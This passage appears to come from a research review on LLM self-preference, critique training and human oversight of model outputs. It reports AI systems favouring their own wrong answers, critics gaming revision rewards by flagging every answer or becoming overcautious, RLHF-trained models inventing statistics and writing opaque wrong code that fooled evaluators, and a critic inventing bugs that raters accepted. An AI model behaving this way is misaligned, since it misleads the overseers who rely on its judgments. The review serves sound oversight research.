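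To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. As recognition improved, self-preference rose roughly in proportion. On one of two datasets, swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preference of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Khullar and colleagues found a weak effect of stated authorship, which seems to conflict with this result. Labels may matter more when a model chooses between two similar texts than when it rates one.

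Later researchers have questioned how much of this preference is bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. The harmful cases, where a model preferred its own wrong answer, arose mostly on questions the model answered badly.

The remaining possibility is that a model judges poorly on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favored the substitute just as often, its preference did not depend on authorship. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. In a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues'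 summary experiment, the effect was reversed. GPT-4 favored its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, by 18 and 23 percentage points on the two datasets.

Some self-preference remained, mainly in larger models. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong answers 23 points more than the substitutes. The overall findings held when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so shared mistakes do not easily explain the remaining preference. They also found that step-by-step reasoning, which the 2025 paper had claimed reduces the bias, reduced it in some models and increased it in others.

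### What a fresh conversation can repair

The bias that Khullar and colleagues measured depends on the conversation, and they recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a judgement. A model trained both to answer and to critique can still use the same weights for both tasks. The main drawback is extra computation, because the model has to read the material again, whereas a follow-up question in the original conversation can reuse work stored from the first reading.

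The same point applies to any comparison of shared and separate critics. If the shared critic reviews an answer in the conversation that produced it and the separate critic reviews it in a new one, the separate critic may do better for a reason unrelated to its weights. Both should review the answer in a new conversation.

How much this helps in ordinary review is less certain. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 pieces with planted errors as the comparison of Claude and GPT-5.4. Claude reviewed them either in the session that contained the production history or in a new session that contained only the finished work.

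| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). It came first in only one of three runs. Song discarded a same-session run whose records could not be verified, and including it would have made the fresh review's advantage over a single review significant. The fresh reviewer appeared to do worse when it knew the original request, though the difference was not quite significant.

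Song's experiment may be a poor test of reviewing in a new session, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model, and the bias is usually weaker for such errors. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from a new session alone. Repeating the review is no substitute, since in another experiment Song describes, a second round increased false alarms by 62%.

Starting a new conversation can't give a model knowledge it lacks. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on medical images, the models still favored their own wrong answers in new conversations.

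Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, similarly found that some self-preference remained in judgments of code after they accounted for difficulty. Twelve models judged whether programs would pass particular tests, each in a separate prompt. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written it. The ratio is probably so large because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake about other models' code, as 97% of all its verdicts were right. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and GPT-5 did not favor itself in the easiest group.

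GPT-5 was an extreme case. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8, and a large Qwen model showed no bias in its own favor. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve models had a statistically significant bias. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on that test but did not remove it.

Shared ignorance may still explain part of the remaining effect in code, since a model that misreads a programming task may misread it the same way in a new conversation.

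### Whether critique training changes the bias

Training can shrink at least the self-correction blind spot. Tsui found that common fine-tuning datasets contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. The median example had no words such as "wait" or "hold on", compared with medians of 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

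The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that fine-tuning enables self-correction when training data is plentiful, and that nobody had explored smaller amounts. Tsui's result suggests that a few thousand examples may be enough to teach self-correction. Reasoning models, which learn from many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too, so we can't assume that these models judge their finished work impartially. Training a model to correct a line while it is still working on an answer may not teach it to give the finished answer a low rating, because these are different skills.

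Critique training could also make matters worse. A model that criticizes thousands of its own answers might learn to recognize them, and in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, models that were better at recognizing their own output also showed stronger self-preference. The later control by Roytburg and colleagues weakens that evidence, so this is only a possibility to test.

Whether critique training makes a model more or less lenient toward its own work probably depends on what the training rewards. The Cohere model, which earned reward by approving its own answers, became more lenient, whereas the verifier that graded DeepSeek's proof generator penalized undeserved praise. To measure the effect on self-attribution bias, a developer could have a model rate the same on-policy answers in its own turn and in a new conversation, before and after critique training. The training has helped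 if the gap between the two ratings narrows because the own-turn ratings of flawed answers fall.

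## What critiques become when they are rewarded for better revisions

Training requires a score for every critique the model writes, and having people judge critiques is slow and expensive. Several research groups therefore use the revision reward, which scores a critique by whether it led to a better answer. No person has to read the critique, so nothing in the procedure makes it useful to human readers.

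### From answer to reward

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, call revision a "proxy task", because a critique's helpfulness remains difficult to measure directly. Their method, CTRL, works on programming problems. A generator writes a program, and a critic responds with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The generator is then given the critique and rewrites the program. Training updates only the critic's weights, using a reward of 1 if the new program passes all of the problem's tests and 0 otherwise.

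To decide which critiques to make more likely, CTRL samples several critiques of the same program and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward of this critique − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight critiques lead to a passing program. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If none of the eight leads to a passing program, they all get an advantage of zero and the critic learns nothing from the case.

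Xie and colleagues count this as a strength because it concentrates training on problems where the critique can make a difference, but it is a weakness for oversight. A critique that correctly names a flaw the generator can't repair gets the same reward as a nonsensical one. A person particularly needs to hear about such flaws, because another round of revision won't remove them.

On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the generator passed 7.9% of problems unaided. It passed 8.4% with a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and 11.8% after the critic was also trained by reinforcement learning on the revision reward. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from revisions breaking fewer passing programs. The share of all programs that went from passing to failing fell from 3.0% to 0.9%, while the share that went from failing to passing rose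 from 3.5% to 4.7%.

Over the same stretch of training, the critic barely improved at telling passing programs from failing ones. Its average F1 score rose from 68.6 to 69.1. Most of its improvement at this task had come earlier, when it learned from critiques written by a model that had been given the test results.

Xie and colleagues also ran a simulation in which good critiquing could make up for poor discrimination. A system that was good at improving its answers but bad at identifying the correct ones could still beat a system with the opposite strengths. That may be fine when only the final program matters, but a human judge who has to accept or reject the program in front of them can't rely on later revisions to make up for poor discrimination.

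### Overcautious and overaggressive critics

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three forms of the revision reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using critics built on the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B. The first rewards a correct revision, the second rewards the change in correctness from the original answer, and the third adds a bonus for correcting a wrong answer.

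| What happens to the answer | Correct revision | Change in correctness | Repair bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Critics trained on either of the first two rewards became too cautious. Their critiques led the generator to spoil fewer correct answers, but improved its repair of wrong ones only slightly because they tended to encourage it to leave its answer alone. Critics trained with the repair bonus became too aggressive. Their critiques led to more repairs but did not reduce the number of correct answers the generator spoiled by following them.

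The first two rewards give the critic the same incentive, because the second differs only by subtracting the original answer's score, which the critic cannot affect. Under both, a critic gains one point by getting a wrong answer repaired and loses one point by getting a right answer broken. The repair bonus also gives one point for a repair, but the critic loses only 0.2 points for getting a right answer broken.

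As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the reviser repairs 20% of the wrong answers that the critic flags, breaks 30% of the right answers that the critic flags, and leaves approved answers unchanged. Under the first two rewards, flagging an answer gives a higher expected reward than approving it only if the critic is more than 60% sure that the answer is wrong. With the repair bonus, that threshold falls to 23%. In Xi and colleagues' main experiments, a Qwen2.5-3B generator got 34% of GSM8K problems wrong. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore do best to approve every answer under the first two rewards and to flag every answer under the third.

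Xi and colleagues argue more generally that all three rewards depend on what the generator does next and so don't account for whether the critic's verdict was right. They found that during training, each reward made the critic's verdicts more accurate on either right or wrong answers and less accurate on the other kind. The cautious critic would therefore leave a human judge unaware of some flaws, while the aggressive one would raise false alarms.

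*ReCrit* (2026) trains the answering model rather than a separate critic, and its reward distinguishes the four outcomes more carefully. The penalty is strongest for turning a right answer wrong and weak for leaving a wrong answer wrong, since the model may just lack the ability to fix it. The repair bonus in *Critique-RL* is zero in both cases. A reward like *ReCrit*'s should make a critic less likely to turn right answers wrong, but it still gives no credit for a correct verdict when the answer stays wrong.

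### Similar revisions, different verdicts

To address this, Xi and colleagues trained the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a point whenever its verdict matches the truth, and no answers are revised. In the second, it gets a reward for a correct revision plus a weighted reward for a correct verdict, and a penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model. They also trained a critic with CTRL, which uses only the revision reward.

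| Critic | Answers correct after revision | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL (revision reward) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage one only (verdict reward) | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages, without the verdict terms in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The generator solved only 36.9% of the problems, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 63.1% on verdicts. CTRL scored 69.3%, just about six points higher.

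CTRL and the critic that had only the first stage of training led to almost the same accuracy after revision, 46.1% and 45.9%, but the first-stage critic gave the right verdict 9 points more often. A developer who looked only at revised answers would see almost no difference between them, but a person who relied on their verdicts would be much better off with the first-stage critic.

Removing the verdict terms from stage two supports the same conclusion. Without them, verdict accuracy dropped from 82.8% to 77.7%, while accuracy after revision dropped only from 48.6% to 47.3%. However, most of the five-point difference in verdict accuracy is improvement that the critic failed to make. The critic began stage two at 78.7%, so training on revisions alone lowered its verdict accuracy by just one point. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the decline was larger, from 68.2% to 61.6%.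 The paper gives no error bars for these runs, and the smaller differences may be noise.

In all of these experiments, the critic was a separate model and the generator was frozen, although both started from the same base. The experiments therefore test the effect of the reward, not the effect of sharing weights. Using separate models evidently doesn't prevent poor verdicts if the critic's reward comes only from revisions. A developer who wants the critic to share weights with the generator could still reward it for correct verdicts.

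In a further test, answers improved after critique even when most of the critic's verdicts were wrong. Xi and colleagues paired their critics with a stronger generator, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics, science and finance. The generator got 21.6% right alone and 29.0% after reading CTRL's critiques. But CTRL's verdicts were right only 21.3% of the time, about what a critic would score by approving every answer. The generator may simply have benefited from a second attempt. The critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning had similar results, with 29.8% after revision and 24.4% on verdicts, so the revision reward did not create this problem, but it did not fix it either. The two-stage critic reached 51.1% on verdicts, but accuracy after revision was only slightly higher, at 30.4%.

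### A critic that earns more by telling less

In an extreme case, the revision reward can favor a critic whose verdicts are worthless. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Critic A points out specific errors, while Critic B calls every answer flawed and supplies its own solution, which the reviser copies.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 40 | 32 | 40 |
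| Right answers flagged, out of 60 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 10 | 18 |
| Right answers broken | 1 | 6 |
| Correct after revision | 69 | 72 |

B has a higher total under all three rewards in *Critique-RL*. The totals are 72 against 69 for correct revisions, 12 against 9 for the change in correctness, and 28.8 against 21.8 with the repair bonus.

Suppose someone has to decide whether one of the original answers is sound. Before reading any critique, they should put the chance that it is wrong at 40%. If A flags the answer, that chance rises to 91% (32 in 35), and if A approves it, the chance falls to 12% (8 in 65). If B flags it, the chance stays at 40%, because B flags every answer.

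B's solutions are still somewhat informative, because a judge could compare one with the original answer and look harder where they disagree. But B is then acting as a second generator, and the judge has two answers to check instead of one.

None of the studies here reports a critic as extreme as B, but some of B's traits do appear in them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) list answer leakage, where a critique gives away the solution, among the known problems of critic models, and they screened it out of their fine-tuning data. Xie and colleagues found that programs revised with CTRL's critiques resembled the originals less than programs revised after self-critique did (average similarity 0.31 versus 0.48). They take this as a sign that the critic recommends structural changes when a program needs them. The similarity score can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish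 necessary restructuring from wholesale replacement.

Developers sometimes design critics that, like B, refuse to approve answers. The critic in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which advises a model on multi-step tasks, is instructed to point out problems and never mention strengths. This suits coaching, and the critic also sees the official score, so it doesn't have to judge whether the attempt succeeded. But a person who saw only its list of problems would have trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one.

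Critics do not always end up giving the same verdict every time. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, which critiques its own reasoning, marked 21% of its final answers as incorrect. It also marked 23% of its steps as incorrect, close to the 19.1% that an automatic labeling method had marked. However, a critic could mark the right number of steps and still mark the wrong ones.

### Paying for the verdict as well

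*RefCritic* starts from the opposite problem, a critic with better verdicts that doesn't help the reviser. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-14B critic on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts and tried it on AIME25, a high-school mathematics competition. Its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before fine-tuning, but accuracy after revision only went from 14.5% to 15.0%. (The generator got about 14% of the problems right, so a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86% on verdicts if the test used the same mix of answers.)

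Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that many reached the right verdict through faulty or superficial reasoning. Others identified roughly where the error was but gave only vague advice about it. The first fault matters a great deal to a human judge, who would be reading a false explanation for a correct verdict.

They then trained the critic with a double reward:

reward = verdict reward + λ × revision reward

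The verdict reward is 1 if the critic correctly labels the answer as right or wrong. The revision reward is the share of eight revisions that come out correct, but the critic receives it only if the original answer was wrong and the critic labeled it wrong. Tang and colleagues first set the weight of the revision reward, λ, to 0, because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, and later raised it to 1.

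With λ at 1, critic A earns 89 points for its verdicts and 10 for its repairs, a total of 99. Critic B earns 40 and 18, a total of 58. B would score higher only if revisions were weighted more than six times as heavily as verdicts. In the second stage of *Critique-RL*, adding just 0.2 points per correct verdict to the reward for correct revisions would put A ahead, by 86.8 to 80.

The double reward raised accuracy after revision on AIME25 to 21.2%. Most of the improvement came from the verdict reward, since a critic trained for just as long on that reward alone (λ = 0) reached 19.6%. On two other competition sets, the revision reward similarly added one to two points or slightly more. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore seems to improve revisions too, at least in mathematics. Xi and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they told the reviser which answers were wrong. This removed the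 advantage of their critic's better verdicts, but its advice was still the most useful.

Neither reward checks the explanation itself, so results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the step where a mathematical solution goes wrong, are more relevant to oversight. Tang and colleagues' Qwen critic scored 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model, and a critic built on a reasoning model rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Neither was trained on labels for individual steps. A person can check a claim that step 4 is wrong far more easily than a bare verdict on the whole solution, so this is progress towards a critique they could use. However, the tests that separated the effects of the two rewards measured only revised answers, so they can't show which reward improved the critics' ability to find the faulty step.

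The critiques also became much longer. The Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,500, and the reasoning model's from 3,000 to 8,000. A reviser can process 8,000 tokens in moments, but a person would have to read roughly a dozen pages about a single solution.

Rewarding critics for correct verdicts requires a known right answer. For tasks without one, Xi and colleagues used a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. They had critics grade news summaries out of 10 and rewarded them for coming close to the reward model's grade. The average gap between the two grades fell from 2.8 points to 1.0. The critics had learned to agree with the reward model, so they would be good judges of summaries only if the reward model was.

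### When a better revision is good evidence

In some settings, the result of a revision can reveal a lot about the quality of the critique. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a process in which people critique a model's description of a video, and the critique must lead the model to the correct final description. According to the paper, this requirement forces critiques to be accurate, cover every error and include a fix for each one. Any error a critique missed would remain in the description.

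The argument is sound for that process, where people write the critiques and the whole text has to be right. It applies poorly to a mathematics problem where only the final number counts. The reviser can reach the right number by ignoring what the critique says and starting again, and a critique that names one of three errors may be enough to prompt that. Rewarding critiques for better revisions should therefore make them more informative when the reward covers every part of the answer and the reviser can do little without the critique.

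Models can also exploit the obvious alternative, which is to reward critiques for resembling human-written ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critic rewarded for covering the contents of human critiques learned to produce far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a score that also penalized irrelevant points, but late in training the critic began repeating the same critique. They fixed this by telling the model that compared the critiques to first check for repetition.

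*EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates critics both by comparing their critiques with human references and by giving the critiques to frozen models to see whether the models' answers improve. It includes the second test on the grounds that comparison with references can miss whether a critique contains anything one can act on. The results on MATH show that the second test can also miss things that comparison with references would catch. Neither test involves a person using the critique to judge an answer.

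### Critiques that people prefer

The best evidence in favor of revision rewards comes from a study that asked people to compare critiques. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, developed a method called RCO, which covers conversation, summaries and general questions as well as mathematics and code. Many such tasks have no single right answer, so the reward depends on whether a judge model prefers the revision to the original. They call this critique utility:

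critique utility = probability that a revision written with the critique beats the original answer

To estimate critique utility, they had the generator write five revisions for each critique. A large Qwen model compared each revision with the original twice, swapping their order the second time. The utility is the average of the ten results, with a win for the revision counting as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Seven wins, two ties and a loss would give 0.8. As with CTRL, the formula doesn't account for whether the critique is true or whether the original answer was flawed. If the judge model tends to rate longer answers higher, a critic can get a high score by requesting more detail in an answer that was already fine.

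RCO worked well by its own standard. With GPT-4 as the judge, a critic built on Llama 3 8B scored 84.3 out of 100 for critique utility, compared with 75.8 before training and 82.2 for the much larger Llama 3 70B. Its critiques also led to more correct answers. On the MATH problems, accuracy after revision was 32.3% with the trained critic and 25.4% with the untrained one.

Yu and colleagues also found that all five of the critics they trained improved at picking the better of two answers, a task they had not been trained for. The Llama 3 8B critic went from 69.7% to 77.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of this skill. So rewarding a critic for better revisions can also improve its judgment. But a critic that finds fault with every answer can still pick the better of two, so improving at this task doesn't mean it can tell whether a single answer is sound. A human overseer often has only one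 answer to look at.

Three doctoral students then compared critiques of 200 answers without knowing anything about a reward. Their overall preferences favored RCO against every rival.

| Rival to the RCO critic | RCO preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| The same model, trained on preferences between critiques | 38% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
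| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 18.5% | 15.5% |

These results count against the idea that revision training makes critiques unreadable or useless to people. The first and third margins are large, but the second is only 76 wins to 59 losses, and a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in six if people had no preference. In that comparison, the RCO critic lost on conversation and general questions but won on summaries, mathematics and code.

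The second rival is the most interesting because its training rewarded the critique itself, not the revision. But its preference data came from the same large Qwen model rather than from people, so the comparison can't show how RCO would fare against a critic trained on human ratings. The students also agreed with one another on only 58.5% to 63% of the critique comparisons.

More importantly, the students were judging the critiques as advice to a reviser. They were told to pick the critique that was more "accurate, thorough, clear and constructive for refinement of the actor model" (the actor model is the generator), and to pay special attention to its suggestions for improvement. They did not have to decide whether the answer was sound, and nobody counted how many of its flaws they noticed with each critique.

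Sometimes the same critique both gives good advice and describes the flaws well. One answer in the study was a short program to calculate how many grams of chips someone could eat within a calorie limit. The program assumed 4 grams per calorie, which the question never gave. The RCO critique pointed out that this figure had no basis, although it reversed the ratio to 4 calories per gram. The rival trained on critique preferences also objected to the figure, but suggested a wrong formula instead. A reviser and a human judge would both want to know that the figure had no basis.

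In another case, the reviser and the judge need different things. Asked what a steel rocking chair is made of, a model replied that steel is a structural element used to make chairs. The RCO critique recommended adding the type of steel, the manufacturing process and the materials of the seat and backrest. The revised answer was fuller, but a judge who wanted to know what was wrong with the original would have learned little from most of that advice. The rival critique was worse because its request for academic citations led the reviser to invent a study.

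The students' reasons for their choices also suggest a difference between critiques for revision and critiques for oversight. They tended to favor RCO's critiques for being accurate, clear and constructive. The rival's critiques were often more thorough about the errors, but vaguer about what to do and sometimes wrong. A reviser needs to know what to do next, but an overseer might accept vaguer advice in return for a fuller list of errors, if the list was reliable.

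Researchers have to measure directly whether a critique helps people find flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did. Asking people which of two critiques they prefer is a poor substitute. In Yu and colleagues' data, these preferences did not even predict how well the critiques worked for revision. The RCO critic's lead over its three rivals ranged from 8.5 to 50.5 percentage points when students compared critiques, but only from 19.5 to 22.5 points when they compared the resulting revisions. The students were told to consider usefulness for revision, so there is even less reason to expect their preferences to track how well a critique exposes flaws, which nobody had asked them to consider.

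## What human judges learn from a model's critiques

If revision rewards don't ensure that a critic is useful to people, one remedy is to train it on people's ratings of its critiques. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2024. Their critic helped reviewers find more bugs, but it also led them to report more bugs that did not exist. Ratings reward good critiques only if raters can tell a true critique from a convincing but false one. This problem affects both shared and separate critics.

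### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how much of what a model can detect ends up in its critiques. They compared three abilities by the quality of the answers each one produces.

| Ability | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Generation (G) | The average quality of a single answer |
| Discrimination (D) | The model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed |
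| Critique (C) | The model writes two answers and critiques them, a person checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism is kept |

The differences between these scores are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. D − G measures how well the model detects its poor answers, and C − G measures how much its critiques help select better ones. D − C measures how far its ability to detect flaws exceeds its ability to explain them.

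In an invented example, half of a model's answers are flawed, so half of all random pairs contain one sound answer and one flawed one. The choice between two answers only matters in these mixed pairs. If the model recognizes the flawed answer in 80% of them and guesses in the rest, it ends up with a sound answer in 70% of all pairs (D). If its critiques explain the flaw in only 60% of the mixed pairs, choosing by the critiques and guessing in the rest gives a sound answer in 65% of all pairs (C). D and C differ by only 5 points, yet the critiques fail to explain a quarter of the flaws that the model recognizes.

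This gap matters most to a human judge. A developer can use discrimination alone, by discarding answers the model rates badly without needing to know what is wrong with them. But a judge who learns only that an answer is flawed must either trust the model or look for the flaw without help.

On summarization, discrimination was better than critique, so the models could apparently detect problems that their critiques did not mention. The same was true of 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model has to make every clause of a logical formula true. Critique was better than discrimination on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. One possible reason is that a program checked every critique on these artificial tasks, so a critic could guess that a digit was wrong and get credit if the guess was right, whereas the discriminator had no such chance. Saunders and colleagues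 consider this a real advantage of having a human in the loop, as long as the person can check a claim more easily than find the flaw.

The gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger. It stayed about the same on summarization and may have narrowed on most of the artificial tasks, but it tended to widen on RACE.

The critiques may have left out less than the summarization gap suggests. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed, without detecting any flaw in the summary at hand. The people whose labels were treated as correct also missed flaws.

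More recent models still differ in how well they explain the flaws they detect. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave models long solutions and asked whether each was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model found the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3 found the first error in 79% when it was also shown a correct solution. Models therefore seem to miss some errors because they lack knowledge, which better training in explanation would not fix.

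### A critic trained on human ratings

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model built to help the people who rated ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT was a separate model that started from the same checkpoint as the versions of ChatGPT it was compared with. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe how they trained it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

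Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to detect, they were asked to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, with instructions to favor those that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. A reward model was trained to predict these ratings, and the critic was trained with reinforcement learning to score highly on the reward model.

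Because the bugs were inserted, the raters knew what a good critique should contain. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, on both natural and inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters who had no known bug to refer to disagreed too often for their ratings to train a good reward model. So human ratings worked best as a training signal when the raters already knew the answer, but people most need a critic's help when they don't know it.

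With that advantage, the method worked well. According to OpenAI, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on natural bugs, partly because CriticGPT made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. (In the paper's abstract, 63% is the preference for model-written critiques over human ones.) On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about fifty minutes per critique.

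However, the more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include both a real bug and an invented one. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but on naturally occurring bugs it could also be less comprehensive. To get fuller critiques, McAleese and colleagues forced the model to quote more passages from the code and comment on each one. They then chose among 28 candidate critiques by this score:

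score = reward model's rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

Raising the bonus increased the average number of quoted passages from two to five. The critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting would help raters most, because finding out would have required collecting separate training data for each one.

Contractors working with CriticGPT received its critique already filled in, and could delete or edit its comments and add their own. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those of contractors working alone, so the contractors had evidently removed some of the critic's false claims and left others in. A second trainer preferred the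 assisted critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading about problems that did not exist.

Another experiment by McAleese and colleagues shows how hard it is to measure the benefit of critiques when the flaws aren't known in advance. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the contractors reviewed only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, which explains some of the difference. It is also uncertain whether they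 were right to lower the ratings, since a false but plausible critique would have had the same effect.

CriticGPT's reinforcement learning used only requests for critiques, so training it to write answers at the same time can't explain why it reports bugs that don't exist. A critic trained to write for people can still mislead them, even if it doesn't share weights with the model that writes the answers.

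### Training answers to convince evaluators

If raters can't check a critic model's claims, the model might learn to write critiques that only sound right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the equivalent problem in models' answers. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on a reading task and a programming task, with 250 questions each. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, far too little time to read the passage. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a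 program was correct, and could write and run tests.

For reading, they used one reward that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages and another that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They intended this to mimic evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

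| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, so most of the rise in approval was unjustified. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing. Evaluators spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they had not become careless.

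Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. It backed one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. After RLHF, the programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that evaluators wrote.

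Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF was responsible. They found from the code that during training the reading model was given only a short opening portion of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

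They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, the language model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

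Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning also contributed. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They found that the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this affected the results.

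Evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models. The reanalysis mainly weakens the claim that standard training produces such models. It also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that models rewarded for actual correctness misled evaluators far less often. As with CriticGPT, much depended on whether the reward was based on what was actually true.

### Training solutions to be easy to check

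However, rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that people can follow its solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

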